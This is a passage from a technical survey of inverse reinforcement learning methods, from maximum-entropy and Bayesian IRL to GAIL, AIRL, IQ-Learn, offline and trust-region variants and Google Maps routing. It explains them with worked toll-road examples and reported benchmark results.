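For the original two roads, the model gives the toll road a probability of $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. At $\theta=0$ this is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Adding the gradient to $\theta$ gives $\theta=-0.2$, a toll probability of 0.45 and a new gradient of −0.15. The steps shrink as $\theta$ approaches $\ln(0.3/0.7)=-0.847$, where the toll probability is 0.3. This time the answer doesn't depend on the starting point, because the objective has a single peak when transitions are deterministic.

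Sometimes no finite weight gives the best fit. If the driver never paid in the recorded trips, lowering the weight would always improve the fit. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that discourages large weights, which also makes sense because feature averages from a limited number of trips are uncertain.

Listing every route across a city is impossible, so their algorithm works one junction at a time. A backward pass starts at the destination and, for each road segment, sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes from that segment to the destination. The probability of each turn is the part of this sum that comes from routes taking that turn, divided by the whole sum. The logarithm of the whole sum is called the soft value. A forward pass then applies the turn probabilities from the starting point onward to compute the expected visits to each segment, which give the model's expected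 feature totals.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum-entropy model to a fifth of the usable taxi trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Its most likely route matched at least 90% of the actual route's distance on 53% of trips, compared with 47% for the margin method of Ratliff and colleagues and 43% for predicting the fastest route. The closest competitor, at about 51%, sets the probability of each turn from the total reward of the best route after it. The maximum-entropy model gave the recorded routes nearly three times as much probability as that competitor did, by geometric average, so its advantage was larger in estimating the probability of each route than in predicting the most likely one.

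Recent projects still use the same update. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fraud at the payments company Ant International. The researchers had their model continue from real fraudsters' opening payments, compared its continuations with the real ones, and raised the weights of features that appeared less in the model's versions. The reward is linear, so an analyst can read off, for example, the weight on switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejected payment. Fraud detectors improved when trained on the generated sequences, which shows that the sequences are realistic enough to be useful, but not that the weights are the fraudsters' actual motives.

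In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that one reward explains all demonstrations. Their algorithm alternates between sorting trajectories into groups and fitting maximum-entropy weights to each group. They tested it on 20 simulated walks across a small grid, half by a walker who preferred grass and half by one who preferred rocks.

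### When outcomes are random

The derivation above assumes that a driver who chooses a route gets that route. If the environment is random, the entropy of whole trajectories comes partly from the expert's choices and partly from the randomness of the transitions, as Gleave and Toyer show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Maximising this total entropy favours actions with unpredictable results, whether or not the expert likes them.

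Suppose the free road crosses a drawbridge that is up half the time, and the driver doesn't mind waiting for it. There are now three possible trajectories: the toll road, the free road with the bridge down, and the free road with the bridge up. With a toll weight of zero, maximum entropy over trajectories gives each a probability of one third, so the bridge alone raises the free road's share of trips from one half to two thirds. Matching a driver who pays the toll on 30% of trips then takes a toll weight of only −0.154, instead of −0.847 without the bridge, so the fitted weight leaves out most of the driver's dislike of tolls.

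The remedy, which Ziebart and others introduced in 2010, is to maximise only the entropy of the choices, called causal entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each term depends only on what the expert knows when acting. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as removing the "bonus entropy" that the environment contributes. Under the same feature constraints, the solution is the noisily rational policy with soft Q-values. The toll weight is again −0.847, with or without a bridge.

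Ziebart and colleagues had used a different workaround in 2008. They multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its random transitions, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. This removes the bonus in the drawbridge example, but it makes the modelled driver too willing to take risks when outcomes differ in reward. For example, if a road gives a reward of either 0 or −4 with equal probability, its average reward is −2. The approximation averages $e^0$ and $e^{-4}$ instead, which is equivalent to a guaranteed reward of about −0.67. The problem doesn't affect the taxi results, because transitions on the road map are certain.

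### A probability for every reward

A weight of −0.847 says nothing about how much data it came from. Three tolled trips out of ten would give the same answer as 300 out of 1,000. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed returning a probability for every candidate reward. Their method starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the demonstrations. The likelihood then measures how probable the demonstrations are under each reward, and Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior:

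$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s,a;r)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s,b;r)\big)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $Q^*$ is the Q-value assuming the expert acts optimally after the current action, and $\alpha$ is $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the temperature.

Suppose we have ten trips, three of them tolled, and a uniform prior over toll weights of −2, −1 and 0. With $\alpha=1$, these weights imply toll probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50. The likelihood is the toll probability cubed, times the free-road probability to the seventh power. After dividing by the total, we get:

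| Toll weight | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.00070 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.00217 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |

The probability that the driver doesn't mind tolls is still a quarter. With 30 tolled trips out of 100, the weight of −1 would get more than 99.9% of the probability. But the best-fitting weight is −0.847, which the prior excluded, so this high probability would only mean that −1 fits better than the other two weights.

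More data also can't settle the ambiguities described in the last section. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping give the demonstrations the same likelihood, so their relative odds remain those set by the prior. A prior is therefore another way of choosing among rewards, but the choice is explicit, and the posterior shows how much uncertainty remains. Ramachandran and Amir suggested priors for different kinds of task, such as one that favours rewards near zero in most states. They also stated a theorem that Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to taking the most probable reward under one of these priors, the Laplace distribution. The logarithm of that distribution has the same form as the penalty in the linear programme.

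A user who needs one policy from the posterior can average the rewards and solve the task once. Since the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, the best policy for the average reward has the highest expected return over the posterior. The average toll weight here is −0.93, so that policy always takes the free road. It doesn't reproduce the driver's 30% of tolled trips, which count as mistakes under the average reward.

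Ziebart and colleagues criticised a side effect of this turn-by-turn likelihood. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The probability of each turn depends only on the best route after it, so the two first roads get 50% each, and the two routes that share a road get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The closest competitor in the taxi tests was also based on the turn-by-turn likelihood.

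When more than a few rewards are unknown, there are too many candidates to list. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, changes one reward slightly at each step, recomputes the Q-values, and accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. If the change makes a different policy optimal, the algorithm updates the policy. Each update usually takes little computation because the new policy resembles the old one, but a long walk still requires a lot of planning.

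### Bayesian methods for larger tasks

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments. More recent methods rely on an asymmetry between rewards and Q-values. Computing optimal Q-values from a reward means solving the task, but the reverse takes one step:

$$r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{b}Q^*(s',b)\Big]$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples Q-values and computes the reward from each sample. ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states, but it still needs many samples.

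*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sampling with variational inference, which picks a convenient family of distributions and adjusts the parameters until the resulting distribution is close to the posterior. In this method, QVIRL, a neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal Q-value. It also outputs a list of numbers for each state-action pair, and the similarity between two pairs' lists determines how strongly their Q-values are correlated. Together these outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values. The correlations matter because choices reveal only differences between Q-values.

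Training minimises the sum of two terms, one that is small when the distribution makes the expert's actions probable and one that is small when the implied rewards stay close to the prior. The formula above takes a maximum over several Gaussian variables, and this maximum is not itself Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues approximate it by combining the actions two at a time and replacing each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

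An experiment on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each, compared QVIRL with two other methods. These were ValueWalk, used as the reference for the true posterior, and AVRIL, a variational method from 2021 that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90% of the time, ValueWalk's 89% and AVRIL's 52%. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for optimal behaviour, policies based on the average reward scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL.

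QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen images and 20 demonstrations, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. Behaviour cloning scored 19.1 and 597, and IQ-Learn, a non-Bayesian method based on Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740.

The evidence for calibrated uncertainty comes from the small grids, where ValueWalk could supply a reference and the rewards were Gaussian, as QVIRL's prior assumes. The Atari scores are evidence that the policies work, but they don't measure whether the posterior is right. In large tasks, QVIRL also needs a hand-set weight to balance the demonstrations against the prior, a balance that Bayes' theorem would otherwise determine. The width of the posterior therefore depends partly on tuning. The uncertainty was still useful for choosing what to ask the expert. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, QVIRL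 learned substantially more from demonstrations that started in states it selected than from those that started in randomly chosen states.

### What each method needs

| Method | Assumption about the expert | Result for the toll-road driver | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest margin | Always takes a best action | A weight of 0, with no margin | One linear programme if the whole policy is known |
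| Feature matching | Has a reward that is linear in known features | The right mixture, with a weight of 0.3 or −0.7 | One full solution of the task per round |
| Maximum entropy | Has a linear reward and is noisily rational | A weight of −0.847 | One soft solution per gradient step |
| Bayesian | Is noisily rational, with a reward drawn from a known prior | Probabilities of 0.18, 0.56 and 0.25 for three weights | Up to one solution per sample, for thousands of samples |

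Maximum entropy seems the best default of the four for predicting or imitating behaviour in one environment. It can handle inconsistent experts, gives a probability for every route and has a single solution on a road map. The Bayesian approach is worth the extra computation when demonstrations are few or a wrong reward would have serious consequences, because it can show that the data are compatible with very different motives. Its posterior represents uncertainty about one fixed reward, not a reward that is itself random.

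In their original forms, all four methods need the transition probabilities or a simulator, and the last three must solve the task repeatedly. Shah and colleagues estimate that the work in a maximum-entropy step grows with the product of the number of states, the number of actions and the trajectory length. On the Pittsburgh map, with 900,000 transitions and a trip of 100 segments, one step would take about 90 million small calculations for each destination. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the work by considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes, but a robot with continuous joint angles has no finite list of states to go through.

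## How are rewards learned when a task is too large to solve repeatedly?

Every update in maximum-entropy IRL needs a policy that is optimal for the current reward. For a walking robot, finding that policy usually takes reinforcement learning. Standard Q-learning methods need more than a million steps to learn an Atari game from its true score, according to *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, training from scratch after each of a hundred reward updates would take over 100 million steps.

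Most of the work of solving the task again after each change to the reward is redundant, because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. Since 2016, researchers have mostly avoided this inner loop either by improving the policy a little after each change or by rewriting the problem so that only the policy or only the reward has to be learned.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

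Finn, Levine and Abbeel took the first route in 2016 with guided cost learning. For a reward $r_\theta$ computed by a neural network with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the demonstrations' log-probability has the same form as in the taxi model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

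The second average is over trajectories from $p_\theta$, the distribution produced by a noisily rational agent with the current reward. Sampling from $p_\theta$ directly would require solving the task, so guided cost learning samples from a policy it already has and corrects the average with importance weights. Each trajectory's weight is proportional to its probability under $p_\theta$ divided by its probability under the sampling policy.

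In the earlier toll-road example, suppose the current toll weight is −0.2 and the sampling policy picks each road half the time. In 100 sampled trips, the 50 tolled ones count for $e^{-0.2}=0.82$ each and the 50 free ones count for 1 each. The toll road's weighted share is 41 out of 91, or 45%, which matches the exact model.

The correction becomes unreliable when the sampling policy rarely produces the trajectories that the reward favours, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. The algorithm therefore also trains the sampling policy to maximise the current reward plus entropy, which moves it towards $p_\theta$. As a further safeguard, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe mixing in a rough model of the demonstrations while the policy is still poor. Training alternates between the reward and the policy,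 without having to finish one before updating the other. The original algorithm's policy-search method required the robot's movements to be close to linear over short periods.

### A discriminator in place of a reward

Learning a reward may be an unnecessary step if the aim is only to imitate the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that running IRL, and then reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. A penalty on the reward function determines how to measure closeness, and with no penalty the match is exact. The rewards are the multipliers that enforce the match, just as Ziebart and colleagues' weights enforced a match between feature averages.

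An exact match is a poor target when the expert's occupancy measure comes from a few recordings, since the learner could then never do anything absent from them. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to a softer measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels). Training maximises

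$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[d_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. If the discriminator is flexible enough to take any value at each pair, we can maximise each term separately. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{d_E}{D}-\frac{d_\pi}{1-D}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

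The learner then takes one policy step with $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward, and the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour. Ho and Ermon took the policy step with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change at once.

On the two roads, the expert pays the toll on 30% of trips. The best discriminator, and the reward it gives, depend on what the learner currently does:

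| Learner's tolled trips | $D^*$, toll road | $D^*$, free road | Reward, toll road | Reward, free road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The learner gets more reward on whichever road, toll or free, it takes less often than the expert does. Once the learner matches the expert, $d_E=d_\pi$ and the discriminator outputs one half for every pair. Both roads then earn 0.69, so a new learner trained on that final reward would not learn to prefer either. Because the discriminator's output only corrects a particular learner at a particular point in training, a perfectly trained GAIL produces a good policy but no usable reward.

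Ho and Ermon tested GAIL as an imitation method on nine simulated control tasks, most of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On the larger tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL needed about as many simulator steps as TRPO had taken to train the experts from the true rewards. It therefore removes the repeated inner loop but still requires roughly one full run of reinforcement learning.

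### Getting the reward back out of the discriminator

Fu and colleagues kept the contest between learner and discriminator but changed the discriminator's form, so that a reward would remain at the end. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the discriminator is

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}}$$

Only $f$ is learned, since the learner's own action probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is known and can be inserted directly. At convergence $D$ is still one half everywhere, but this now requires $\exp f=\pi$, so $f$ equals the log-probability of the expert's action. For the two roads, $f$ is log 0.3 and log 0.7, and the difference of −0.847 is the same toll weight obtained from maximum entropy.

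The learner's reward at each step is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Maximising total reward therefore means maximising $f$ plus the policy's entropy, so the learner solves the usual soft problem with $f$ as the reward.

But $\log\pi$ is the soft advantage, which mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. To separate them, AIRL builds $f$ from two networks:

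$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The second part is a potential-based shaping term. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the expert's soft advantage is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which is also a state reward plus a shaping term. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then recovers the true reward and $h$ the soft value, each up to a constant. The proof also assumes that the discriminator and the policy reach their optimum, and that the environment links all states through choices, the condition that Cao and colleagues used.

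We can check this in the three-square corridor, with the expert who moves towards G 90% of the time. If both networks are set to zero at G, then $g=-2.79$ and $h=-4.88$ at A, and $g=-2.55$ and $h=-2.44$ at B. For a move from A to B, $f=-2.79+0.9\times(-2.44)+4.88=-0.11$, which is log 0.9. These values of $g$ are the ones in the state-based row of the earlier table. AIRL would return the same numbers for an expert whose true reward was the prize of 23 in that table.

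In small random environments with 16 states, where the true reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered that reward when its reward network took only the state as input. When the network also took the action as input, AIRL returned something close to the advantage instead. That shaped reward mostly failed when Fu and colleagues tested transfer to changed environments.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt imitation. With 50 demonstrations of Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version, 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. Fu and colleagues also built a discriminator for whole trajectories, following a theoretical proposal that grew out of guided cost learning, but it scored −671. This discriminator gets only one label for the many decisions in a trajectory, and it overfitted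 easily.

### One Q-function instead of a contest

Adversarial training can be unstable because each network's target moves whenever the other changes. Garg and colleagues showed that the contest is avoidable. The usual IRL objective is

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)$$

where the averages are over discounted totals along trajectories, $H$ is the causal entropy and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward. The maximisation over rewards widens the gap between expert and learner, and the minimisation over policies closes it. IQ-Learn reduces this to a single maximisation in four steps.

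1. **Replace the reward with a Q-function.** For a fixed policy, let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's actions. Each Q-function then corresponds to exactly one reward, $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]$. Garg and colleagues call this mapping the inverse soft Bellman operator. Because it is one-to-one, searching over Q-functions excludes no reward.
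2. **Simplify the learner's terms.** The sum $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)$ is the learner's expected return with the entropy bonus included, which is just the average of $V^\pi$ at the starting state.
3. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed $Q$, the policy that minimises the objective is the noisily rational one, $\exp(Q-V)$ with $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. A formula replaces the inner optimisation.
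4. **Substitute it back.** With a squared penalty of strength $1/(4\alpha)$, what remains is

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_E\Big[r_Q-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}r_Q^2\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big],\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

This objective is concave in $Q$, so it has no local maxima that fall short of the global maximum, although representing $Q$ with a neural network can introduce some. After training, $Q$ determines both the policy and the reward.

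In the two-road example, let $Q$ be $q$ on the toll road and 0 on the free one. Without the penalty, the objective is $0.3q-\log(1+e^q)$, which again peaks at $q=-0.847$.

That agreement arises because the discounted values cancel from one step to the next along a demonstration. Without its penalty, the objective becomes the discounted sum of $Q-V$, the log-probability of the expert's action at each step. Behaviour cloning maximises the same sum without the discounting. The transitions therefore enter the objective only through the penalty. Among the shaped alternatives, the penalty also favours the reward with the smallest squared values where the expert goes, much like the convention of Belomestny and colleagues.

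In continuous action spaces the sum over actions has no simple formula, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate $\exp(Q-V)$. Improving this network lowers the objective towards its value under the exact policy. The method again uses two networks, but $Q$ alone now determines the policy's target.

With one demonstration per task, Garg and colleagues' method scored 5,227 on Humanoid, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues acknowledged that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics. Recovering a reward means subtracting the expected value of the next state from $Q$, which requires a sampled next state or a model that predicts one, and errors in $Q$ carry over to the reward. A high correlation on the training task is weaker evidence about how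 well the reward would work under different dynamics.

### When no new interaction is possible

With the methods above, new behaviour can usually be tested in a simulator, but a hospital can't test a half-trained treatment policy on patients. Offline IRL learns from a fixed dataset instead. IQ-Learn has an offline version that trains only on the expert's transitions. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a second, larger set of transitions from behaviour of any quality, which shows the effects of actions even when the behaviour isn't worth copying.

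Zeng and colleagues first train several neural networks on the transitions, each of which predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. Together, the networks form a world model, a learned substitute for the environment. Reinforcement learning inside such a model tends to find places where the model's predictions are wrong in the learner's favour. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the predictions are uncertain, based on the largest of the networks' uncertainty estimates.

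The second stage finds the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, given an agent that plans in this penalised model. It alternates between improving the policy and taking a gradient step on the reward. The gradient is computed by comparing the expert's real trajectories with those the policy generates in the model. Maximum-likelihood IRL had already used this alternation online. If the reward steps are small enough, the policy can adapt as the reward changes.

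Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in the likelihood is at most proportional to the world model's average error on state-action pairs that the expert visits. The transitions therefore need to cover only the part of the environment that the expert visits. For rewards that are linear in known features, they also show that any point where the gradient is zero has a likelihood close to the best possible, given enough data.

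The experiments used three simulated robots and three transition datasets for each, with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The method scored highest in six of the nine settings, but at least one competitor beat it in each of the three Hopper settings. On Half-Cheetah it scored 7,641 with transitions from a mediocre policy and 11,231 when the dataset also included expert-level behaviour, an improvement consistent with the theory about coverage. The expert scored 12,175 and behaviour cloning 4,472.

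Assuming that a doctor behaves like the fitted agent requires care, because the agent avoids regions where the researchers lack data, while a doctor may choose or avoid a treatment for reasons unrelated to the dataset. If the dataset has little coverage near the doctor's decisions, the recovered reward has to compensate for a penalty that was never part of the doctor's preferences.

### Making each update an improvement

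Alternating small steps saves computation, but an individual reward step can still make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, looked for an update that never does. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the expected log-probability of the expert's actions, and let $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be an approximation that holds the learner's policy fixed while the reward changes. They prove that

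$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}})\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}})-C\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. The two sides are equal when the reward does not change. Choosing the new reward to maximise the right-hand side therefore guarantees that the likelihood never falls, assuming a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and an exactly optimal policy at every round.

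However, this guarantee is trivial if $C$ is used as stated, because maximizing the right-hand side leaves the reward, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. With the policy fixed, changing rewards by at most $\epsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty always exceeds this gain because $C$ is larger than $2|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Chen and colleagues say that $C$ is often too large and makes the updates too small.

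Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with a coefficient that it adjusts to keep the reward changes near a chosen size. It also uses a differentiable measure of change and an approximately optimal policy. The case for PIRO therefore rests on its experiments, which cover five MuJoCo tasks and four harder robotics tasks. Each method got one demonstration per task, or ten for manipulating a pen with a robotic hand. The average scores over five runs include:

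| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | Maximum-likelihood IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand with pen | 1,063 | 44 | −9 | −594 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

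PIRO performed best on eight of the nine tasks, all except Hopper. On Ant and Humanoid, plain maximum-likelihood IRL was already close to the expert, so most of PIRO's advantage over adversarial methods on those two tasks doesn't come from controlling the reward step. The maze results are better evidence that PIRO's additions help. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

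IQ-Learn scored about a third as high as the expert on Humanoid, whereas it nearly matched the expert in Garg and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of experiments used different demonstrations, training budgets and implementations, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIRL, a method that keeps each policy exactly optimal for its reward without fully re-solving the task after every reward update. TRIRL makes a large change to the reward, improves the policy only within a limited distance of the old one, and then shrinks the reward change to match the resulting policy.

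Suppose the two roads have equal reward under the current estimate, so the learner splits its trips 50–50, and the next step would lower the toll weight to −0.8. Limiting how far the policy can move acts like a penalty on departing from the old policy, scaled by a multiplier $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1, the best policy within the limit pays the toll on 40% of trips. A noisily rational driver with a toll weight of −0.4 would do the same. TRIRL therefore sets the new weight to −0.4, which keeps the reward and policy consistent.

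This works in general because of two facts. Maximising reward plus entropy, minus $\eta$ times the divergence from the old policy, is the same as solving the unrestricted problem for the reward

$$\frac{\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}}{1+\eta}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward after the large step. And since the old policy was optimal for the old reward, $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ differs from that reward only by shaping. The new policy is therefore optimal for the average of $\tilde r$ and the old reward, with weights 1 and $\eta$, which amounts to taking $1/(1+\eta)$ of the original step.

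Like GAIL, TRIRL gets the direction of each step from a discriminator, but it blends the discriminator's output into a lasting reward. The target is the log-ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's, multiplied by a large factor $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the learner approaches the expert and the log-ratio shrinks towards zero, but $\beta$ times the log-ratio doesn't have to. Diwan and colleagues prove that each round brings the learner's occupancy measure closer to the expert's if the log-ratios and local policy updates are exact.

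The TRIRL experiments covered the five usual MuJoCo robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2, and walking and running with a Unitree G1 humanoid, all in simulation. Across 20 random seeds per task, TRIRL's aggregate score was 2.4 times that of existing imitation methods, using a mean that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of results. The best variant departs slightly from the theory by enforcing the limit separately in every state. A variant that follows the theory more closely did poorly on the G1. The comparison did not include PIRO, and most tasks used 30 demonstrations instead of one, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

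Diwan and colleagues also froze each learned reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. A reward that only corrects the learner it was trained with should fail this test. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the new policies scored 0.98 with TRIRL's reward and 0.35 with AIRL's in a point maze, 0.63 and 0.10 on Ant, 0.70 and 0.08 on Half-Cheetah, and 0.36 and 0.12 on Hopper. AIRL had the better Hopper policy during the original training, 0.68 to 0.49, but its reward then trained a much worse new policy, so good imitation is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

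### Planning on the world's roads

For route recommendations, Google's engineers knew the map and its transitions, so they kept the inner loop and reduced the computation it required. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes how they divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and trained the models in parallel. They also merged road segments that offered no choice into the next segment and split up unusually complex junctions. In a test region, these two changes to the graph made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy.

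Receding Horizon Inverse Planning models the driver as noisily rational for the first $H$ decisions and as following the single best route after that. A standard shortest-path search finds that route with little computation. Setting $H$ to 0 gives a version of the margin method of Ratliff and colleagues, setting it to 1 gives the turn-by-turn likelihood of Bayesian IRL, and setting it to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL. A horizon of 10 was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Its developers suggest that real drivers may plan this way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

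Training the worldwide driving model took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over many machines. For cars, the number of exactly predicted routes rose by 15.9% relative to the hand-designed baseline. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested only in selected cities, it rose by 24.1%. The gains over the next-best IRL method were just 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively.

In tests on nine cities, the size of the reward model affected accuracy far more than the choice among three algorithms. With the largest reward model, accuracy for cars was 49.9% for the Bayesian method, 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for the new algorithm. With a simple linear reward, the new algorithm reached only 45.5%, compared with 42.7% for the baseline.

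Most of the large model's parameters are adjustments to individual roads. In Nottingham, one adjustment corrected for a map that marked a usable road as private because of a gate that never closes. These adjustments improve the routes, but they reflect errors in the map as well as drivers' preferences, and an adjustment learned for one road does not help with a road that opens next year.

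## How can a dense reward be recovered for control and robot tasks?

A recovered reward can be correct and still be slow to learn from. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every failed attempt earns 0. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

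After the first success, the robot still has to determine which actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Basic Q-learning updates each action's value from the value of the next state, so the first success raises only the Q-value of the last action. The second success raises the Q-value of the action before it, and in a twenty-step task the first action gets no credit until the twentieth success. Faster algorithms pass credit back over several steps at once, but a single success isn't enough for them to distinguish useful actions from harmless mistakes.

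A dense reward helps with both problems. If every wrong choice brought an immediate penalty, the robot could rule out one action per failed attempt and would finish by the 21st attempt.

### The advantage already contains the solution

The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is this kind of reward. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others, as in the shaped version of the corridor. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show why it makes learning easy. If the highest reward in every state is zero, no policy can collect a total above zero, and always taking the best action achieves that maximum. Every state therefore has an optimal value of zero, and an action's optimal Q-value equals its immediate reward. The learner can pick the action with the highest immediate reward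 without considering later rewards. In 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning improved faster with the optimal advantage as its reward than with the original reward.

Computing the advantage from a reward requires $Q^*$ and $V^*$, which means solving the task. Recovering the whole advantage function is at least as hard as finding the best policy, because anyone who has the function can read off the best action in each state without further training.

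Part of a dense reward is easy to recover from demonstrations, because the log-probabilities of a noisily rational expert's actions are soft advantages. But we can estimate these only in states the expert visits, and a robot in training spends much of its time in other states, such as after knocking over a cup. Practical methods therefore use a rougher dense reward and add information about those other states.

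### Discriminators for the stages of a task

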